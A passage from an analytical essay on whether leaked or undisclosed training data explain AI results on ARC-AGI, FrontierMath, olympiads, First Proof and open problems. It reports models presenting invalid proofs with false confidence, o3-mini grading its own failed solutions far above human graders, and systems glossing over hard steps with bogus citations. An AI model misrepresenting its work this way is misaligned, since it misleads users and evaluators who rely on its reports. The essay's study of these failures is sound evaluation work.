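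That 81 percent supports Marcus more than the MIT result does. The competition entries were programs for solving ARC puzzles and clearly not general intelligence. The chance of a narrow system scoring high on ARC, as used in the odds formula, was therefore clearly not small, so o3's score by itself was weak evidence of breadth. It was better evidence that the same model, according to OpenAI, had also set records in mathematics and programming.

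Marcus exaggerated when he wrote that there had been no external scientific scrutiny. ARC Prize is independent of OpenAI and had run o3 on puzzles that it does not publish. ARC Prize called the result a "genuine breakthrough", though Chollet wrote in the same post that he didn't think o3 was AGI and that it still failed some very easy tasks. However, outsiders could not examine the model or its training.

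### The released o3 on the same puzzles

OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same 100 puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41 percent at the low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right.

The high setting is the natural one to compare with December's, but its result is almost useless because 63 puzzles are missing. The full score would have been about 30 percent if the model had failed all of them and about 93 percent if it had solved them all. It would probably have been far below 93 percent, because the answers that came back sooner were more often right and the missing puzzles tended to be harder. ARC Prize asked people not to report the 82 percent as a score.

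OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the new model was not the one from December. The company had tuned the new model for chat and other products, and offered it with less computing power. OpenAI also said it had not directly trained the new model on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thought the model had probably been exposed to it indirectly, because the public puzzles are widely available online.

The drop from 75.7 to 53 percent has several possible causes, and the lack of ARC training is only one of them. A cheaper model making fewer attempts would likely score lower even if the 300 puzzles had contributed nothing. The comparison is consistent with Marcus's suspicion but can't confirm it.

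Marcus wrote that the "crown jewel" of the demonstration did not readily replicate and that this "speaks volumes". He said he had "Theranos vibes", referring to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud case. He also suggested that, if the two measures were the same, the released o3 might be worse than the MIT system of the previous November, which he said scored 61 percent.

His headline is literally accurate, since nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the December score with a model they could buy, and customers had reason to be annoyed. But a replication has to test the same system, and OpenAI had changed it. The April results are therefore much better evidence that the broadcast was a poor guide to the eventual product than that the December score was false.

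Scores above the disputed level later became common. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 98.5 percent for that model on the original ARC-AGI test, and scores of 97.5 percent or more for several of Anthropic's Claude models. These results don't show what o3 would have scored in 2024 without its practice puzzles.

### Who owned FrontierMath?

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, was meant to be very hard to prepare for. It consists of original, unpublished problems from more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Much of the benchmark's appeal was that its problems were private, so o3's score of 25.2 percent could hardly have come from problems that had leaked onto the web.

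On the day of the o3 broadcast, Epoch updated its paper for the fifth time and added a sentence thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, this was the first public sign of the connection. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems still didn't know about it. In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong, and the rest of the arrangement became public.

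According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50 problems for which it would see only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

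The secrecy was partly contractual, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI. Epoch asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling its contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but Epoch conceded that many of them had not known. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians.

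Besiroglu also disclosed that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but the agreement was only verbal. He cited the held-out set as a way to verify results independently, though it was unfinished and couldn't yet be used for that. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the set "we are developing".

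Even a strict promise not to train on the problems would have allowed other uses. A developer can test many versions of a model on a benchmark and keep whatever raises the score, without training on any of its problems. The discussion under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* raised the subtler possibility that OpenAI had used the problems to check a process reward model, which scores steps of reasoning and would then help to train the main model.

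### Marcus's demand and OpenAI's answer

In an interview at Davos on January 20, Marcus called on OpenAI to disclose any direct or indirect training on the problems, any data augmentation, its business arrangements with Epoch, and how much of a competitive advantage those arrangements had given it. He added that if the company would not be transparent, "we should not take them seriously" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

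This demand is well made because it covers more than copying the problems into the training data and doesn't presume that OpenAI did any of these things. Meyer had asked OpenAI a similar question and was still waiting for a reply when the article appeared.

Within days, Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, replied on social media that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". McAleese also denied that OpenAI had trained on data derived from the benchmark, "inspired" by it, or aimed at it "in particular". McAleese was "extremely confident" of this, on the grounds that OpenAI had downloaded the benchmark long after freezing the training data and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. An Effective Altruism Forum user called bruce recorded these statements, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion separately quoted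 the main one.

The reply covers almost everything Marcus had asked about o3's training. Data "derived" from FrontierMath would include variations on its problems, and "inspired" data would include new problems in the same style. The denial about guiding development covers testing successive versions. If McAleese was right about the order of events, the problems could not have affected o3, regardless of what OpenAI's access allowed it to do.

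Some outside evidence fits that order. Epoch says OpenAI used a set of 180 problems dated November 26, 2024, which was 24 days before the broadcast. That would have left very little time to build a training program around them. But OpenAI may have had earlier batches, and the date doesn't show when it froze o3's training data.

The denial came from one employee, without documents, and outsiders had no way to check it. It also does not rule out heavy training on difficult mathematics with checkable answers, which Marcus would want to know about and OpenAI would have no reason to hide. Such data can raise a score on FrontierMath without targeting it "in particular". As with AlphaGeometry, this would be a respectable way to build a good mathematical system, but it would weaken the inference from the score to ability in other subjects.

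Still, a specific denial from someone close to the work deserves some weight, especially since any colleague with access to the records could have exposed a false one. In April, Marcus wrote that the FrontierMath demonstration had been "fishy" because OpenAI had privileged access that it didn't acknowledge. He was right about the access, but his post doesn't discuss McAleese's denial, which had been public for about three months.

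### Two scores for the same model

Epoch ran its own test of the released o3 and published the result on April 18, 2025. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* puts the score at around 10 percent, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI reported in December. Many readers took this as confirmation that something was wrong with the original claim.

But OpenAI's bar for o3 in December had a lower and an upper part, showing two scores, and the lower score matched what Epoch later found. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer noted that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each had one score of 10 percent or less and another of 25 percent or more. He didn't know what produced the higher scores. They might have involved extreme amounts of computing, software tools, or a majority vote, in which the model tries a problem many times and submits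 its most common answer.

The gap was just as wide for o3-mini. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32 percent of the problems when it could run Python code, while Epoch's test gave 11 percent. Glazer had read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model was fairly good at catching its own mistakes and going back until it settled on an approach.

This is useful evidence about leakage, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need thousands of lines of trial and error to produce it. Similarly, if the December version of o3 had memorized answers, it should have been able to give them even with little computing, yet with little computing it did about as well as the April version. More computing therefore explains the gap between 10 and 25 percent better than memorized answers do. It isn't a complete explanation, because the released model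 could have learned from the same data as its predecessor, and practice on similar problems might help only when a model has time to use it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the possible reasons for the difference between its results and OpenAI's:

- OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and organize its work.
- It may have allowed more computing per problem.
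- It used the set of 180 problems, and Epoch used a later one of 290.

Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, attributed the lower scores to OpenAI having optimized the released o3 for cost, speed and everyday usefulness. This agrees with what the company told ARC Prize, but again, nobody outside OpenAI could test the explanation.

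Many FrontierMath problems may also have been easier for a model than they looked. A former IMO silver medalist raised this suspicion in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The writer had been "really freaked out" by the 25 percent and then tried o3-mini on high school competitions. On problems that needed a proof, it did somewhat worse than the writer had done in ninth grade. Problems with a numerical answer often reward familiarity with a standard idea and careful calculation, whereas a proof usually takes more invention.

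OpenAI's own figures gave some support to this. It reported that o3-mini solved more than 28 percent of the hardest problems in the set, compared with 32 percent overall. The drop would probably have been much steeper if difficulty for people were a good guide to difficulty for the model. But Epoch found a steep drop in its own run, so OpenAI's result may have depended on how it ran the test.

On this view, o3's score of 25 percent would be a poor measure of mathematical talent even if it involved no misconduct. This is close to Marcus's general position.

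### How much can 50 held-out problems show?

To address this, Epoch withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI so that scores on those problems could be compared with scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, the access probably helped. But with only 50 problems withheld, the comparison could easily miss a real advantage.

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem drawn at random from problems of this kind. Its score on n such problems will vary by chance, with a standard error of

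√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.25 and n = 50, the standard error is √(0.1875 / 50) ≈ 0.061, or about 6 points. A model whose true rate is 25 percent will score between about 13 and 37 percent on 50 problems about 95 percent of the time. The formula agrees with the errors Epoch AI published for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which were 3 points for a score of 38 percent on 290 problems and 6 points for a score of 19 percent on 48 problems.

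The score on the other 250 problems has an error too, of about 2.7 points, and the error of the difference combines both:

√(0.061² + 0.027²) ≈ 0.067

A gap would need to be about 13 points to stand out clearly from chance, so the held-out set could have exposed a very large leak. If o3 had been no better than earlier models, at 2 percent, it would have solved about one of the 50 problems instead of twelve or thirteen. A leak that raised a true score of 17 percent to 25 would probably have gone unnoticed.

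The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how much choosing between versions could inflate a score. On 180 problems, a score near 25 percent has a sampling error of about 3 points. If a developer tested ten equally good versions and announced the highest score, it would on average be about 5 points too high, and less if the versions tended to solve the same problems. That would distort the result, but it could not turn 2 percent into 25. Using the scores to guide months of development could have a larger effect, but McAleese denied that this happened.

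Epoch AI has since published comparisons for several later OpenAI models. The figures in the table come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark, and Tier 4 is a later addition of about 50 exceptionally hard problems.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch withholds them |
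|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is fair, but the results aren't strong evidence that there was no leak. They are far from independent, because newer models tend to solve the problems that older ones solved. The withheld problems may also be easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the problems OpenAI could see. Comparing the scores of Google's or Anthropic's models on the two groups, neither of which those companies have had access to, would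 show whether the withheld problems are easier.

The bottom row shows a gap of 10 points in the opposite direction, which is the one we would expect from a leak. By the formula above, its standard error is about 7.5 points, and Epoch AI considers neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. The data are compatible with no advantage and with one of 20 points. The protection against leaks is also weaker in Tiers 1–3, because OpenAI has all the questions and lacks only the solutions to 53, so it could in principle have worked out the answers itself. It has no access to the 20 withheld problems in Tier 4.

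None of these rows concerns o3. The held-out set was not ready when OpenAI announced the 25 percent, and the company then released a different model. OpenAI paid for the test, owned the problems and had most of the solutions, and the public did not know this when it judged the December score. No one has established whether any of this raised the score. I think the evidence points fairly clearly against a large effect, because the extra computing accounts for the gap and nothing has contradicted McAleese.

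### FrontierMath in late 2026

Models without OpenAI's access soon passed the disputed 25 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's 38 percent is the clearest case, since Epoch ran the test itself and OpenAI has exclusive rights to the problems. This shows that a language model could get well past 25 percent without seeing the answers. That makes o3's score much less surprising than it seemed at the time, though it doesn't prove that o3 had reached 25 percent that way a year earlier.

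Keeping a problem secret also doesn't guarantee that it is new. According to Epoch AI, no model had answered one Tier 4 problem correctly until GPT-5.4 Pro did, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had never heard of the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to search the web and look up papers, and finding the right old paper is a useful research skill, but the author meant to test a different one.

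In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores on the two versions are therefore not strictly comparable, and o3's 25.2 percent comes from an early version of the old set.

The errors could help test for leakage. If some of the old reference answers were wrong, a model that had memorized the answer key would have repeated them, while a model that solved the problems itself would have been unlikely to give the same wrong answers. Epoch has records of many old runs and could look for such matches.

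OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but that access can now raise its score only slightly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The model therefore missed at most one of the problems that Epoch withholds. OpenAI also reported 87.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, higher than the 83 percent for its own previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

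## Do AI systems solve problems too new to have leaked?

FrontierMath's problems were secret, but OpenAI could see most of them. A model can't have been trained on a test written after its training ended. For such a test, c in the leakage formula is zero, so the observed score equals a, the model's accuracy on problems it hasn't seen.

Even without a leak, a model would do better on next year's olympiad if its developer had trained it on fifty years of olympiad problems and a million variations of them. A new problem can also be so close to an old one that the old solution needs only small changes. And a model that can search the web during the test may find a solution that someone posted the day before.

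### The USA Math Olympiad of March 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested six models on new problems from the USA Math Olympiad (USAMO). Davis and Marcus later wrote about this test. The USAMO has six problems, each requiring a full proof, and each model attempted every problem four times.

The four graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the 2024 contest, then marked anonymized solutions, with two graders for each problem. A solution could earn up to 7 points, with partial credit for real progress. The USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so the researchers checked solutions from online forums and based their own scheme on them.

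| Model | Average score (out of 42) | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2.1 |

None of the nearly 150 solutions earned full marks. Yet on contests that ask only for a numerical answer, the best models of the time did about as well as top human competitors. Those high scores came from the same research group's MathArena project, which also uses recent contests to avoid leakage, so leaked answers probably don't explain the contrast.

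A more likely explanation is that developers had rewarded the models for correct final answers, which is poor preparation for writing proofs. Outsiders could see signs of this training in the solutions alone. Reinforcement learning had taught many models to put a final answer in a box, and they did so even when the problem didn't call for one. On the fifth problem, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition but still gave 2 as the answer. Petrov and colleagues blame the habit of boxing a single answer.

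### False claims of success

Davis and Marcus did not think the low scores were shameful, since many professional mathematicians also find these problems very hard. They worried more about the models' false confidence. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but a user who trusts a chatbot's plausible proof has no such warning. AlphaProof can fail to find a proof, but Lean rejects any wrong proof it produces.

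Petrov and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked two of the models to grade the solutions and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The human graders gave o3-mini's solutions an average of 0.9 points, but o3-mini gave them 19.5.

Two people objected publicly to the USAMO results. The AI researcher Lucas Nestler accused the researchers of faking them and posted an o3 proof of the second problem. Davis and Marcus showed that this proof was also invalid. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, made the more serious objection that the result depended on how the researchers had prompted the models.

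Davis and Marcus agreed that prompts can matter, but said it was up to the defenders to show that better ones would have helped here. The developers had built these models for complex reasoning and had probably already given them hidden instructions to work carefully. High school contestants think hard without being told to, so a model that needs telling has a weakness. Most importantly, Davis and Marcus had seen no evidence that any prompt would get a model to admit it couldn't solve a problem.

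The prompt included an instruction to show every step of the proof and a warning that human judges would grade the answer, but no mention that the model could report failure. A student in an exam may also hand in a doubtful proof in the hope of partial credit. So the test is better evidence that the models couldn't write these proofs than that they couldn't recognize a failure.

MathArena now tests this second ability directly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a monthly set of conjectures that recent papers have disproved. The researchers ask each model to prove them. Grading is fairly easy, because any claimed proof of a false statement must be wrong. On the August 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. On a companion set of questions with definite answers, it presented all its wrong answers as guesses. The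 best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes claimed to have proved false statements.

Davis and Marcus were right about the models of early 2025. But they also suggested that language models needed something like AlphaProof's symbolic checker to avoid the problem, and GPT-6.1 Sol's results on research mathematics are strong evidence against that. (It could run Python and other mathematical software during the test, but ordinary calculation doesn't check a proof.)

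Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the 2026 USAMO, whereas no model had reached 5 percent a year earlier. MathArena has since retired its competition benchmarks and draws new questions each month from recent research papers. The top score on these questions rose from just under 20 percent for GPT-5 to 80.6 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol in about a year. The models have no internet access during the test, so they can't look up the papers.

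The monthly sets also allow a check for leakage, because some appear before a model's release and some after. A model that had learned published answers should do better on the older sets. Dekoninck and colleagues found that models' scores on sets from before and after their release were almost always very similar.

### Gold medals in July 2025

On the 2025 IMO problems, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got full marks on the first five and nothing on the sixth, which only six contestants solved completely. Each system's 35 points were exactly enough for a gold medal, and 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. In MathArena's test of publicly available models on the same problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with an average of 13 points, and no other model averaged more than 7.

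The table sets out what each company had disclosed at the time, according to Davis and Marcus.

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| System | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | An unnamed language model |
| Training | New reinforcement learning techniques that can use more theorem-proving and problem-solving data; a curated collection of good solutions | "New experimental general purpose techniques" |
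| Instructions | General tips on IMO problems | Not disclosed |
| Supervision of the test | IMO | OpenAI |
| Grading | IMO | Judges hired by OpenAI |

DeepMind says the system practiced on similar problems. Studying a collection of good solutions to math problems is an obvious way to prepare for an olympiad, and it could have taught the system a great deal even if the collection included none of that year's problems.

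OpenAI said that nothing in its system's design was specifically oriented towards mathematics. This may well be true, but a general technique can still produce a narrow system if the developer applies it to narrow data. Reinforcement learning works for chess, programming and olympiad problems, and a model's strengths depend heavily on which of these it is trained on. OpenAI's statement was about techniques, but Marcus also wanted to know about the training data.

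Davis and Marcus thought the proofs from OpenAI's system suggested that it was something other than a standard language model, and that this cast doubt on the claim that it would work in many fields. The system wrote like someone muttering reassurances during an unprepared talk, and it solved a geometry problem with more than 300 lines of algebra, while DeepMind's system gave a classical argument. Their inference is weak, because if the training rewarded correct reasoning and ignored presentation, the prose could be ugly whether or not the system worked in many fields.

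Besides their questions about training and cost, they asked whether the systems could handle other kinds of mathematics or science, how much specialist expertise had gone into the training and augmentation, and whether the new techniques explained the odd style. The answers would have helped to determine whether the systems were better at reasoning in general or very well prepared for the contest.

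Terence Tao had refused to comment on self-reported results. He thought people should be wary of comparing AI systems with one another or with human contestants unless someone other than the competitors had set the rules for a controlled test. In her Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization could not validate the AI systems' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped.

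Riehl also pointed out that AI systems often generate many solutions and submit the best one, as if several students had worked separately and handed in their strongest paper. This can make an enormous difference. Suppose a system solves a problem in 30 percent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

or 97 percent, provided the system can recognize the correct solution. Announcing the method beforehand, as Tao wanted, would tell readers whether a score came from one attempt or a thousand. It would not tell them what the system had trained on.

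OpenAI ran its own test, so outsiders can't strictly rule out that someone copied the solutions or helped. However, both systems failed on the problem that almost all the contestants failed on, and anyone slipping in answers from the web or from a mathematician would probably have covered that one too.

### Huang and Yang's open method

Davis and Marcus came across a report by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang just before publishing their essay. Huang and Yang had used a multi-step procedure and carefully written prompts to get Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems. For two of them, the prompts had to include problem-specific hints. Davis and Marcus thought this made the result less clear-cut but called the report's transparency "delightful".

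Even without those two problems, the remaining three are worth 21 points, while the same model averaged 13 in MathArena's test. Bryan's objection was therefore stronger than Davis and Marcus had acknowledged in the spring, although hints about particular problems are much more than better prompting.

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the contest, so the problems could not have been in its training data, and Huang and Yang did not retrain it. Much of the gap between the public and secret models could apparently come from how people ran them. But nobody outside Google knew what data Gemini 2.5 Pro had been trained on, so even this openly described method relied on undisclosed training data.

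### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, the IMO was no longer much of a challenge for AI systems. Chen (2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, was the first to achieve a perfect score of 42. The model was the lightest of three versions. Huawei also announced a perfect score.

The conditions were better than in 2025, at least as RedNote described them. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit their answers by a deadline. The rules forbade human help, and the IMO's organizers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

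Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he had also given the problems to four other systems and that all of them scored 42. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, whose open model Kimi K3 he used. The test was informal, and the IMO didn't grade the answers.

RedNote promised to make its model open-source but gave no details. Releasing the model would let outsiders run it and test it on whatever they liked, but they still wouldn't know what it had trained on unless RedNote published the data too.

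### First Proof

Olympiad problems are unusually easy to prepare for, because there are decades of past papers with solutions. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians started a project called First Proof to test AI on problems with no past papers. They published ten questions that had come up in their own research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They had solved all ten, usually in about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later.

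First Proof's questions call for proofs, which human experts currently have to grade. Abouzaid and colleagues remarked that FrontierMath's short answers are well suited to reinforcement learning. Developers who want to train a model for First Proof have no equally simple way to score its attempts.

Even these questions were hard to confirm as new. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, publicly available models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems in the organizers' own tests, and two were correct. One of the correct proofs was for the ninth problem, for which a nearly identical proof turned out to exist already. A proof sketch for the first problem was also in an archived copy of its author's website, but the models failed to solve that problem because they couldn't fill in the gaps.

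Companies did better with their internal models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the company's ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had at first thought a sixth was correct, but it turned out to be wrong. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved six problems, according to most of the experts who assessed its work.

OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and chosen the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training, and James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that it solved two problems at first and at least three more as training continued over the following days. The questions were public that week, so they were not strictly a test written after training had ended. OpenAI did not report training on them, and the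 answers were still encrypted, but the episode illustrates why the organizers wanted tighter control.

For the second round, in June 2026, they ran everything themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss them with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data.
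2. The organizers tried the problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped two because the answers followed quickly from existing papers. The models solved none of the ten that remained.
3. Four AI systems, all using only publicly available models, had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. They could download papers.
4. Thirty expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two assessed each solution.

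A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one system produced passing solutions to seven of the problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credited the best system, ProofCouncil, with six or seven and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro with four or five, giving ranges because some solutions were borderline. Academics built ProofCouncil around the same OpenAI model and added other models for it to consult when it got stuck. ProofCouncil cost about $3,200 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone.

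First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round on October 14. This time the problems had proofs of up to 12 pages, and wrong answers could earn negative scores, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they couldn't solve it.

| Round | OpenAI's public model alone | Best system using public models |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 4 or 5 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

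With only ten problems a round, a gain of two or three could easily be due to chance. But the October problems allowed longer proofs, and each was solved by at least one system, so there is no sign that the June results were a fluke.

### Old ideas in new problems

The second problem of the June round is the best example of a new problem whose solution isn't very original. The mathematician Richard Schwartz had recently solved a famous problem about Möbius bands, the loops you get by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends, by proving that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he posed a version in which the strip consists of triangles that change shape in a prescribed way, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem.

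Schwartz had written beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. The borrowing was obvious because they reused his labels for parts of the figure. Two of the three solutions never cited his paper. The referees considered this unacceptable, but they couldn't fail a correct proof for bad citations alone.

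Whether the systems remembered Schwartz's paper from training or downloaded it during the test, they had to understand the proof well enough to adapt it to a different kind of map, which takes more than recitation but much less than inventing the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems generally did best when a problem resembled something in the literature.

One exception was a problem about random processes, which one system solved in a way that differed from the authors' and impressed the referees. Another was a probability problem, for which ProofCouncil proved a family of cases that appeared to be new, although it missed the connection that the human authors considered their main idea. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth, who estimated that it had taken him about two weeks of part-time work.

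The referees also noticed that systems often wrote out the routine steps in great detail and then glossed over the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. The false confidence that bothered Davis and Marcus in 2025 was still common in June 2026.

### How much can leakage explain?

Leakage can explain very little of the contest results since July 2025. Scores rose from under 5 percent to near-perfect on successive contests whose problems were too new for any model to have memorized. A few problems may have closely resembled ones from older contests, but excluding them wouldn't change the scores much. If one of the five problems that OpenAI and DeepMind solved in 2025 had been a disguised copy of an old one, removing it would lower their scores from 83 percent to 80 percent, or 28 of a possible 35 points.

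Practice on similar problems is a much more likely explanation. DeepMind said it had used such material, and the models' behavior in the USAMO test shows how strongly training affects what a model does in a contest. People prepare the same way. Riehl recalled giving up calculus and linear algebra in her last year of high school to concentrate on olympiad problems. Nobody considers that cheating, but it means an olympiad score is a limited guide to other abilities. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom Riehl quoted, said that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there.

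Kimi K3 may be another example. It was one of the four models that Das said had scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO. In First Proof's October round, a system built on Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems, and every solution it submitted had major errors. The software around the model may have contributed to the failure, and Das's test was informal. Still, these two results are what one would expect from a model trained heavily on olympiad mathematics, and they support Marcus's warning about reading too much into olympiad scores.

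The same comparison counts against Marcus in the case of GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of those ten problems. Olympiad practice alone can't account for that result. OpenAI may have trained the system on a great deal of research-level mathematics, and First Proof doesn't show how much. But the system's range within mathematics is already far wider than that of the narrow contest specialist Davis and Marcus had reason to suspect in July 2025.

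### What became of the "pure fantasy"?

Shortly before the 2025 IMO, Eric Schmidt forecast AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year, or by about the middle of 2026. Davis and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", arguing that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first problem from a well-known list of Paul Erdős's questions that an AI system solved by itself and for which no one could find an earlier solution in the literature. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed in May. By October, the company had released hundreds of papers on open problems in a single day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer thought that day might be the biggest in the history of mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

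Whether Schmidt's forecast came true on time depends on what counts as a world-class mathematician. In June 2026, the best publicly available model still failed about half of First Proof's problems, which experts had typically solved in days or weeks. But OpenAI's internal model had already passed a much harder test, the unit distance conjecture. Schmidt was at worst somewhat early, and calling his forecast "pure fantasy" was a bad misjudgment.

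Davis and Marcus have a better case if the standard includes more than proving things. Abouzaid and colleagues stress that mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts needed to answer them. First Proof leaves both out, and as of June its organizers had no concrete proposal for testing either.

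## Can hidden training data explain AI proofs of open problems?

The authors of First Proof had solved their problems and kept the answers to themselves. An open problem has no known answer, so a model that solves one can't have memorized the proof. Its training data could still have contributed in several ways:

- Someone may already have solved the problem in a paper that the experts missed or forgot.
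- The literature may contain methods that come close to solving it.
- The developer may have trained the model on a huge number of synthetic theorems with proofs, as DeepMind did with AlphaGeometry.
- The developer may have used the open problem itself as a training exercise and rewarded any attempt that passed a check. AlphaProof did something close to this when it practised on variations of the 2024 IMO problems.

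If a forgotten paper already contains a solution, the problem wasn't really open. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote, in a post that is now gone, that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, those solutions already existed. A model might also have seen private, unpublished work, which became an issue with the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. If neither happened, the proof is new, and the training only explains how the model was able to find it.

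### Correctness, novelty and the source of the ability

People who argue about an AI proof are often asking different questions, such as whether the proof is correct, whether it is new, or how the system became able to produce it. Each question needs different evidence.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | A check in Lean, or experts who read the proof |
| Is it new? | A search of the literature and the judgment of people who know the field |
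| How did the system become able to produce it? | An account of the training, or experiments that compare differently trained models |

Whether a proof is correct is a separate question from whether it is new, and disclosing the training data has no bearing on correctness. Disclosure would mainly help explain the AI's ability to produce the proof. It could also help a little in judging novelty, because people could search the data for an earlier version of the argument.

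### The unit distance conjecture

Place n points on a plane and count the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how high that count can go. With a million points, some simple arrangements give these results:

- A straight line with unit spacing has 999,999 such pairs.
- A square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points with unit spacing has 1,998,000, because most points have four neighbors.
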